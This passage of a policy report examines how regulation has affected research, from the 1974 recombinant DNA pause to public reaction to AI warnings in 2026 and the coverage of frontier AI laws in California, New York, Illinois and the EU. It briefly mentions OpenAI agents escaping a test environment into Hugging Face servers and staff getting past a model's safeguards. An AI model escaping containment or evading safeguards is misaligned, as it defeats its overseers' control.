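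Drug research may have suffered more. Koski (2025), in *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments*, followed the world's largest research spenders in pharmaceuticals and biotechnology from 2013 to 2023, as different countries adopted strict privacy laws. Four years after a law took effect, the affected firms were spending about 39% less on research. The decline was larger for smaller firms and for those without foreign affiliates. Kang and Kao, as described in the UCLA Anderson Review, found that small firms also lost many drug-development partnerships after the GDPR, while large firms lost few. Some of these losses must come from the limits that lawmakers deliberately placed on using patients' data.

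### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They asked colleagues to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and experiments that would insert genes from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Scientists generally did so, although no law required it.

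About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with rules that required stronger containment for more dangerous experiments. Containment could mean a sealed laboratory, or bacteria too weak to survive outside one. A few experiments stayed off limits. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned these rules into detailed guidelines for the institutions it supported. It began to relax them at the end of 1978, as the feared accidents did not happen.

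The field doesn't seem to have suffered for long. Scientists at Genentech and their partners made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it as a drug in 1982. But nobody can say how much sooner this might have happened without the pause. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think the alarm was a mistake.

The government imposed the second pause in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It also asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects. The NIH later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. One difficulty was that scientists adapt the MERS virus to mice to test treatments, which technically makes it more harmful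 to a mammal.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. By early 2019 it had approved two influenza projects. The funding ban directly stopped the 11 projects that received no exemption, and the ten exempted projects show that officials had drawn the ban too broadly. There are no good figures for chilling, meaning how many virologists avoided permitted experiments because the work looked too similar to the paused projects.

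### Why some losses lasted

Stem-cell research recovered partly because the uncertainty ended and partly because scientists continued the work with donors' money or foreign partners. Recombinant DNA researchers also had an alternative, since they could do many experiments with weakened bacteria. The pathogen controls and the French labour rules left fewer alternatives. A laboratory has to account for every sample for as long as it keeps any, and a French firm bears the extra costs every year that it has 50 employees, so neither had much reason to return to its old level.

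Revising the rules seems to matter too. The NIH began loosening its recombinant DNA guidelines within three years, while pathogen researchers were still complaining about the same paperwork eight years after the laws passed. Recovery was also uneven. Leading universities coped better with the stem-cell policy, and firms with foreign affiliates coped better with privacy laws. A country's total research output can therefore return to normal even if some smaller universities or firms never restart their work.

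These are only a few cases, and they differ in many other ways. Embryonic stem cells were one of the most exciting topics in biology, which made it easier to find donors. A duller field might not have recovered, and that could include AI safety, where much of the research is dull.

### Rules that helped research

In 1976 Harvard's plans for a recombinant DNA laboratory alarmed the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which halted the riskier experiments. A board of local residents heard evidence for months and recommended letting them continue with extra safeguards. The council agreed and passed an ordinance in early 1977. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Having Harvard and MIT nearby surely mattered more than the ordinance, but companies that came there knew the rules, and residents had helped shape them. The NIH committee that oversaw such work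 was still doing so decades later, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*.

Rules can also direct research towards a problem. In 1970 Congress told carmakers to cut two major pollutants from new cars by about 90% within five years, although no company had a system that could do it. They missed the original deadline, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. In the University of Oxford press release of May 2024, Frank Hutter hopes for something similar in AI, where he thinks the right regulation would give companies an economic incentive to move resources from making their best systems more powerful to making them safer.

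In the same release, Stuart Russell calls the complaint that regulation stifles innovation "ridiculous", because "there are more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies." This is a fair reply to companies that oppose any binding rule, but the number of rules doesn't measure how much they deter. A sandwich shop owner can look up the required fridge temperature, while a researcher may be unable to find out whether a regulator will consider an experiment dangerous. The French results also show that regulation sometimes reduces innovation.

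Russell's better argument is that it is reckless to make AI systems more capable before anyone understands how to make them safe. If he is right, the public should want to delay some of the innovation that companies would lose. Anyone who objects to a rule because it stifles innovation therefore needs to show that it would also stop research worth having.

### What may not carry over to AI

The main difference is that a few companies do the most expensive AI research. Large companies usually cope well with regulation. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) reports that profits fell by 8% on average among firms exposed to the GDPR. They fell by almost twice as much among small technology companies, while large ones were relatively unaffected. A frontier developer can pay lawyers to find out what a rule means. A university group studying jailbreaks often can't, so it is more likely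 to give up permitted work.

But if a frontier developer drops a useful experiment, other researchers may find it harder to run it themselves. When stem-cell researchers at one university gave up a project, those at another could raise money and do it. Nobody outside OpenAI can run an experiment on an unreleased OpenAI model without the company's permission.

The recombinant DNA guidelines, the stem-cell policy and the virus pause all worked mainly through federal grants, which frontier AI developers don't depend on. Conditions on grants would bind universities but not the companies that build the most capable models. To reach those companies, lawmakers need duties backed by penalties, as in the pathogen laws. Because of the penalties, they have to write these duties more carefully than grant conditions.

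Biologists in 1974 also had less to lose by stopping. The biotechnology industry hardly existed, and most of them risked little more from a delay of some months than someone else publishing first. AI companies have billions of dollars at stake and fear that a rival will use any pause to overtake them, so a voluntary pause is much less likely to hold.

The effects of AI regulation will also be harder to measure. Aghion and colleagues could compare thousands of firms on either side of a threshold. With perhaps five companies at the frontier, a single delayed training run or change of chief executive could look like the effect of a law.

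Asilomar's scale of containment may carry over to AI better than its pause. OpenAI's agents got from a test environment into Hugging Face's servers, which is roughly the kind of escape the biologists feared. A rule requiring stronger isolation only for tests of the most capable agents would address this, and a student experimenting with a small model could be sure the rule didn't apply.

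## Whether warnings and regulation cause panic

The biologists who called for a pause in 1974 alarmed the public as well as their colleagues. Critics of AI warnings fear this will happen again, and say that talk of catastrophe and the laws proposed in response cause panic. People use "panic" to mean at least four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Meaning of "panic" | What would show it |
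|---|---|
| Flight or disorder among the public | People run, hoard or push others aside to save themselves |
| Exaggerated fear of a technology | Fear is much greater than the risk justifies, or jumps after publicity although the evidence hasn't changed |
| Hurried lawmaking | Lawmakers pass rules within days or weeks, skip the usual scrutiny and soon have to repair them |
| Sudden selling by investors | Prices fall fast, and there is good evidence that the warning was the reason |

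Exaggerated fear is the hardest to show, because that requires knowing the true risk, and nobody knows the risk of human extinction from AI.

### How people react to disasters and new technologies

Sociologists who study disasters find that the public rarely panics in the first sense. Enrico Quarantelli argued in 1954 that people flee in panic only under unusual conditions, when they think they are about to be trapped and feel powerless and alone. In 2002 Lee Clarke reviewed five decades of such research and agreed that panic is rare. People in burning buildings usually help one another, and most of those who escaped from the World Trade Center in 2001 left in an orderly way. Clarke and Caron Chess later argued that officials can be the bigger problem, because those who expect the public to panic may withhold information or overreact themselves.

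A warning about what AI might do within ten years doesn't create Quarantelli's conditions, because there is no exit to run for. An AI attack that cut off a city's power might create them, but any panic would then be caused by the attack rather than the warning.

Exaggerated fear of new technologies is much more common. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* notes that Socrates thought writing would make learners forgetful, and that people later complained that printing bombarded readers with information. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) describes "privacy panic cycles", in which alarm over technologies from portable cameras to drones faded as people got used to them.

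Such alarms keep returning. In 1941, an American paediatrician reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. The psychologist Amy Orben explained the pattern in 2020. Parents and politicians worry about a new technology, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology. Before they have good evidence, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves to that. Orben thinks researchers help keep the cycle going. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes her urging psychologists to ask whether their part in it is "bringing a net benefit to society and academia".

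This history is a good reason to distrust alarm that rests only on novelty. It is weaker evidence against warnings of AI catastrophe, because Orben studied worries about what children watch and play. Those worries seldom came from the people who made the technology, whereas many of the people warning about AI build it. Some old alarms were also right, such as those about leaded petrol, so a fear can't be dismissed just because it resembles earlier ones.

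### What a warning does to its readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best experiments on AI warnings. They tested whether reading about extinction from AI makes people care less about its present harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The three online experiments, run in 2024, included 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States.

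Each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style was the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

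The extinction headlines only slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants still thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result of borderline statistical significance, but there was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

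Reading frightening news once makes people somewhat more worried about the thing it describes. The experiments can't show what weeks of such news would do, because participants read the headlines once and answered straight away. They also took place two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, when the threat was easier to dismiss as fiction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results leave open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulators from present harms. This could happen even if people can worry about both, because a regulator with 20 inspectors has to divide them between the two.

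### Polls before and after the warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 a researcher resigned and company heads called for a slowdown, which brought AI risk to a very large audience. If the warnings caused a jump in fear, polls from before and after should differ.

Warnings and regulation cause little panic. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of American adults held that view in February. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May, and the AP-NORC poll mentioned earlier found 64% in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreed. The three pollsters worded the question differently, so differences of a few points between their results mean little.

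Quinnipiac asked the same question twice, which allows a better comparison. In March, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September it was 53%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share of Americans who are angry about AI also rose, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Most of the hostility therefore came before the September warnings. These questions don't measure fear of extinction, which may still have risen.

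Worry doesn't keep people from using AI, either. In the Rutgers poll, 48% of daily users said they were worried.

Large majorities of Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow progress. In Quinnipiac's September poll of 1,202 adults, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Asked what companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI, not stop it. In May 2025, 77% already wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right even if that delayed breakthroughs, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025).

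These answers look more like a settled preference than a panic, but answering a poll requires no sacrifice. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 69% of the same respondents also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and it is unclear whether they would put that or safety first.

### What happened in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure of the AI race, though he didn't call it fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied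 that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

People had issued such warnings before to much smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares more than 100 million views of Coxon's post with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's when he left OpenAI in 2024, and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg thinks the timing explains much of the difference, because Americans had turned against data centres that spring over local disruption and electricity bills. He also raises the possibility of an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. True claims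 can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the number of views isn't evidence for or against Coxon's claims.

People read, posted and answered polls, and reporters did not describe anyone fleeing or any disorder. Politicians spoke out quickly. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a British Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" development. Senator Bernie Sanders was already backing legislation against superintelligence.

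On 12 September, Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower development. President Trump rejected the idea two days later (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). Congress remained divided and inactive, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). At the end of the month, after a White House lunch, company leaders agreed to voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments, in place of new federal rules. Three months after Coxon's post, California's SB 27 had still not become law. The warnings did not lead to hurried lawmaking that autumn, though the fear of it is reasonable.

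#### The fall in AI shares

Investors did react to the company heads' calls for a slowdown. On 14 September the Nasdaq index fell 0.6%, Nvidia 3.4% and the memory-chip maker Micron 5.3%, and CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) attributes the selling to those calls. But the fall was small and brief, and the Nasdaq reached a record high on 6 October.

The large fall came in November and had other causes. On 5 November the biggest technology shares were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in a day. According to *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would delay data centres. They also worried about higher interest rates, smaller firms' ability to borrow and the returns on AI spending. Oreskovic's *Tech stocks are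 suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026) also links the fall to voters' rejection of data centres. The phrase "AI panic" could mislead that autumn, because Rapley's *Tech stocks crash points to wider AI panic* (2026) used it for investors who wanted to see profits.

Safety warnings don't explain the November fall, though expected restrictions on AI partly do. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the American data-centre capacity planned for 2028 at risk. Regulation can make AI shares less valuable, and an investor who expects fewer data centres has a sensible reason to pay less for shares in a company that supplies their chips. One strategist also noted that volatility hadn't reached the extremes that usually accompany panicked selling.

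### Whether talk of extinction produces bad law or protects large firms

One argument against the warnings is that frightened voters push lawmakers into rules that are too broad. *Socio-technical context for insertable devices* describes a small example, in which a Nevada politician proposed banning even voluntary microchip implants because of unfounded fears of tracking. A more serious example is the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, while anthrax letters were still frightening the country. Scientists were complaining about the resulting pathogen controls years later. But these controls followed real attacks, so they are better evidence of what lawmakers may do after a disaster than of what they do after a warning.

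Another argument, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports it, is that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite rules that only they can afford. The second motive is economically plausible, because a rule that costs every developer $5 million a year takes 0.1% of a $5 billion research budget but 10% of a $50 million one.

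Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and says he has nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That defense doesn't apply to executives who still own shares. In response to the separate claim that fear drives investment, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that the causation may be reversed, because ChatGPT attracted more investment in AI, which then led to more concern about extinction.

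Motives are hard to establish, and they matter less than what a proposed rule would do. A licence that every developer needs would protect large companies whatever its supporters' motives. SB 27 would probably do little to shut out start-ups, because it covers only the biggest spenders. The voluntary agreement at the White House doesn't fit the charge well either, since it created no legal barrier for rivals, though it does suit companies that would prefer to police themselves.

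### The withdrawal of Fable 5

People who want rules early reply that lawmakers will act after an accident anyway, and will act worse if they haven't prepared. The US government partly demonstrated this in June 2026, before most of the warnings described here.

Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times beforehand and met no objection. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes how Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, showed officials a report on the night of 11 June explaining how its staff had got past the safeguards on the underlying model. The next day the government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign nationals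 at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms the order and disputes the reason for it. The company, which has a stake in the dispute, writes that the letter gave no details of the danger, that the technique it had seen exposed only minor software flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. The government's stated worry that hostile users could get past the safeguards had some basis, since Anthropic admits that it can't make a model fully resistant.

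Whichever side was right, some developers' automated work stopped mid-task, and companies hurried to switch to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the model's expected return. By 30 June the government had relaxed the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

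The case only partly supports the reply. The government had no settled procedure for deciding when a released model was too dangerous, and it took a drastic step within a day and reversed it within three weeks. A law could have specified in advance what evidence justifies a withdrawal, how narrow the order must be and how a company can challenge it. Anthropic asks for roughly this kind of process and says the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But Trump had signed an order on voluntary vetting of new models only ten days before the withdrawal, so having some framework on paper wasn't enough. Lawmakers can also write a bad rule when they have plenty of time, but preparing early gives them a chance to hear objections and fix mistakes without rushing.

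### What honest warnings require

If warnings rarely cause panic, fear of panic is a poor reason to keep quiet about a danger. Speakers still shouldn't exaggerate, and they should say whose estimate a number is and what it is based on. Hubinger's 10% is one researcher's judgement, not a measurement or Anthropic's official forecast. By contrast, his colleagues can confirm or deny his statement that the company has no plan for superintelligence.

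People also don't need to exaggerate a risk's probability to justify precautions. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ten million deaths is, on average, as bad as the certain loss of 10,000 lives. People who think the chance of an AI disaster is small can therefore say so and still ask for safety research.

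Warnings should also specify the danger and what people can do about it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. These dangers call for different remedies, and a speaker who says only that AI might kill everyone gives listeners no way to choose between those remedies. Naming a remedy also makes people feel less powerless, and a feeling of powerlessness was one of Quarantelli's conditions for panic.

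In that poll, 74% of Americans also had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. The companies could start to earn trust by telling investors what they tell the public. Anthropic and OpenAI have to disclose serious risks in a prospectus before they sell shares to the public, as Fortune (2026) explains, and the investor Azeem Azhar, quoted in SiliconANGLE, wants Anthropic to list extinction among them. A company can be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, so its wording there should be a better guide to what it believes than an executive's post.

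## Which research AI laws cover, and whether they have slowed it

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most expensive AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Researchers had been among the bill's loudest opponents. Three states have since passed laws on frontier developers, and much of their wording addresses complaints about SB 1047.

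### SB 1047 and the universities

The California Legislature's bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. These developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for a later violation.

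The bill did not exempt universities. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist behind the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, wrote in Fortune that August that it would badly damage academic research. Most universities can't afford to train large models, so they study ones whose weights companies publish. Li expected companies to publish fewer weights if the law held them responsible for what other people did with them. She also objected to requiring companies to be able to shut a model down, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its maker might switch off. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, objected to regulating models at all and wanted laws to regulate their uses instead. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb.

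Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on a model, and that the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer still controlled. The final text supports his second claim and mostly supports his first, though the threshold for fine-tuning was $10 million. Even the largest of Meta's open models that summer, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which was below the bill's main computing threshold.

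Critics of the early drafts had a better case. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill then also covered models that someone could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations. A university group that found a cheap way to train a strong model couldn't have known beforehand whether the bill applied. The $100 million floor removed most of that uncertainty. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the floor would have risen only with inflation.

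Li's argument about published weights is harder to dismiss. Under the bill, a developer would have had to take reasonable care that lightly modified copies of its model didn't pose unreasonable risks, even copies on other people's computers. A cautious company might have kept its weights private in response, and universities would then have had fewer models to study, even though the bill didn't apply to them. Because the bill was vetoed, nobody can know how often this would have happened.

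Newsom gave almost the opposite reason. He wrote that a law limited to the largest models could give the public false confidence, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked Li and other academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), took no position on any particular bill but proposed a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 followed three months later.

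### Compute, cost, revenue or research spending

A coverage threshold is the size, cost or compute above which a law applies to a developer or model. Any threshold is a little arbitrary. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares it to a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, which governments set even though nothing special happens at 66. A clear number is especially useful to researchers, because a laboratory far below it can tell without a lawyer that the law doesn't apply.

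Compute is the easiest quantity to know in advance, since a team has to plan its chip-hours before training starts. But it measures how much effort went into training rather than how dangerous the model is, and newer small models keep catching up with older large ones. Chips also get cheaper, so smaller organisations can gradually afford enough compute to reach a legal compute threshold.

The next table shows what the thresholds in current laws would mean for a university. It assumes chips that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40% of that speed and cost $2 an hour to rent. The last column shows how long a training run would take on all 5,448 chips of Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer.

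| Operations | Where the number applies | Rental cost | Time on Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU guideline for a general-purpose model | $140,000 | 13 hours |
| 10²⁵ | EU presumption of "systemic risk" | $14 million | 53 days |
| 10²⁶ | California, New York and Illinois | $140 million | 17 months |

A university could reach the lowest threshold with an ordinary grant, but it would need exclusive use of a national supercomputer for well over a year to reach the highest.

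A cost threshold doesn't extend to smaller organisations as chips get cheaper, but the law has to specify how to price the compute. SB 1047 used the market price of cloud computing, so a university couldn't have avoided coverage by using donated chips. The New York State Senate's original version of the RAISE Act would have covered only developers that had trained a frontier model with more than $5 million of compute and had spent over $100 million in total on training such models.

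New York later replaced its training-spending test with one based on revenue, which is easy to find in a company's accounts. The revenue test exempts most start-ups from the heavier duties, but it also exempts well-funded companies that don't have customers yet. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. The original test would have covered such a company once it had spent enough on training.

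A threshold based on research spending would cover such a company but not universities. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules on models and rules on uses both face serious objections, and suggests regulating the companies that spend the most on frontier research instead. SB 27's billion-dollar test follows the same idea. The Carnegie paper also notes that rules on uses can be more burdensome than rules on models, which weakens Ng's argument. A hospital or small laboratory that only uses a model might prefer that the model's developer handle the paperwork.

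A research-spending test requires someone to decide which spending counts, but only the few companies near the threshold would need to argue about it. A company that spends $10 billion a year will be over the threshold on almost any definition, and a small one will be under it.

### The laws side by side

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the California, New York and Illinois laws and describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes so quickly. The table compares these state laws' coverage with the EU's.

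| Law | Whom it covers | Who has heavier duties | Research exemption | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those with revenue above $500 million | None for universities | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same | Colleges and universities in the state, for academic research, and the Empire AI consortium | January 2027 |
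| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The same | None for universities | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, from about 10²³ operations | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Models solely for scientific research, and most research before release | August 2025 |

*California SB 53* (2025), as copied in the public database AGORA, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define covered developers in the same words. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version from before the final vote, differs only slightly. All three count affiliates' revenue as part of a developer's revenue, so a large company can't avoid the heavier duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

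The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that only New York's version explicitly exempts academic institutions. The exemption also names Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing to New York's universities. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), as codified, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later.

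These definitions may soon change. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape for years how California manages AI risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027. SB 53 requires it to consider whether developers can find out before training if the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the answer. A definition that did well on all three would deter very little permitted research.

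The EU can change its thresholds more easily than California can. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission may amend them itself, while California's law requires only a yearly review. The think tank fears that the definitions will diverge, and wants a federal definition that is based on dangerous capabilities and updated over time. Such a definition would track risk more closely than a compute threshold does. But developers often can't tell what a model can do until they have trained it, so this approach could bring back the uncertainty of SB 1047's early drafts. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill in Congress that would instead start with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and let officials adjust it.

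### Where Europe's research exemptions end

Because the EU's thresholds are low, its exemptions matter much more to universities. Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service. The second exemption applies to companies as well as universities and doesn't require a scientific purpose.

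The research exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning outside a laboratory or simulation. Suppose a university builds a system that decides which emergency patients to treat first. The team can train it and test it on old records under the exemption, but the exemption no longer applies once they try it on patients in a working hospital. If the law classes the system as high-risk, the team must meet further conditions, which generally include an approved plan, informed consent and a six-month time limit that can be extended once.

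The boundary is sensible, since a bad decision could now hurt someone. But it is awkward for safety research because some failures appear only in real use, and the hospital trial might be the study that reveals them.

The word "sole" creates more doubt. A laboratory may build a model for research and later let a start-up use it, or take money from a company that hopes to use it. A university lawyer may not want to promise that the project's purpose will remain scientific. Article 2(8) protects the early work anyway, so the doubt starts when the laboratory wants to share the model, which is often how other researchers check its results.

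### Four hard cases

#### A university with donated compute

Suppose a company donates enough chips for a university to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Who paid for the chips makes no difference under any of the three state laws. Northwestern, a private university in Illinois, would be a frontier developer under that state's law. The law has a revenue test that spares start-ups its heavier duties, but Northwestern would have those duties because the law counts the university's entire revenue, which is billions of dollars a year.

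The University of Illinois might not be covered by its state's law, because it is unclear whether a public university counts as a "person". The definition lists individuals, companies and associations, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". New York's law would exempt Columbia as long as it was doing academic research. But the exemption covers only universities in New York State, while the law applies to any frontier model that operates there. Read literally, the law could apply to a Massachusetts university whose model New Yorkers use.

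New York's exemption also creates a loophole. A company could supply the chips, let a university train the model as academic research and then buy it. The State Senate's original bill dealt with this by treating whoever received full rights to the model as its developer, but the final definitions don't include that rule. A company that commissioned the work might still count as a developer because it "initiated the training", but one that bought a finished model might not.

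#### A non-profit that publishes weights

All three state laws treat publishing weights as deployment, even if the weights are free. A non-profit that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations but had less than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a short notice about the model and report serious incidents. This is a modest burden, and in New York and Illinois the fines for breaking these duties apply only to large developers.

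Sharing weights privately is easier. California and New York don't count it as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Illinois adds "researching" to those purposes, which helps someone like a linguist studying how a model represents grammar, who isn't developing the model and arguably isn't evaluating it either.

Europe's rules apply to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A non-profit that publishes a model may fall outside them if it sells nothing, but probably not if it sells support. Open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

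#### A start-up that modifies a large model

Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and a start-up uses another 4 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it, at a cost of about $56 million. SB 1047 would have covered the start-up. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines don't, because they would make it responsible as a provider only if it used more than a third of the original compute, which here is 10²⁶ operations.

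The state laws are less clear. They count both the original training and later changes toward the threshold for a frontier model, so the start-up now has a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as one that has itself used that much compute, which the start-up hasn't. The natural reading is that the start-up isn't covered. A lawyer who read only the first definition would conclude that it is, and one more sentence in the law could prevent that mistake.

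MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's original bill also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to mimic larger ones. University groups often distil models because it is cheap. The final law excludes distilled models, which protects that research but also lets a company distribute a small model with some of the abilities of a covered one.

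#### A company that calls its internal use research

The state laws give companies no research exemption. Large developers must manage the risks of using their frontier models internally and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments, so they could not avoid these duties by calling the work research. SB 1047 was similar, requiring safety checks before a model was used for anything except training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance.

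Europe's second exemption is easier to exploit. A company could keep a powerful model off the market for months and call all its internal work research and development. The preamble to the AI Act suggests that a model used only for internal processes falls outside the rules unless those processes are essential to a product for others or affect people's rights. A model that writes most of a company's code seems essential to its products, but a model that only helps design its own successor is harder to classify. OpenAI's internal model in the Hugging Face incident raised the same problem.

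### The trade between loopholes and deterrence

An exemption for named institutions is easy to understand, but companies can use an institution's name to claim it. An exemption for a purpose is harder to misuse this way, but also harder for researchers to rely on. New York combines the two by exempting universities only "to the extent" that they do academic research. This stops a university from selling a frontier model under the exemption, but leaves unclear how much of its work with an industrial partner is exempt.

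A high threshold avoids most of this trade-off. New York, California and Illinois set theirs at 10²⁶ operations, and no university is known to have trained a model with anything close to that. Universities can therefore work freely in all three states, and it makes almost no difference at present that only New York exempts them. The EU's exemptions matter much more because its threshold is 10²³ operations, which a university can pass overnight.

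The high threshold also leaves out cheap research that may be dangerous. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. If lawmakers respond by lowering the threshold, they should also write a research exemption. New York's exemption would be a good start if it covered universities in other states and restored the rule about buying a model.

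### What has happened since the laws took force

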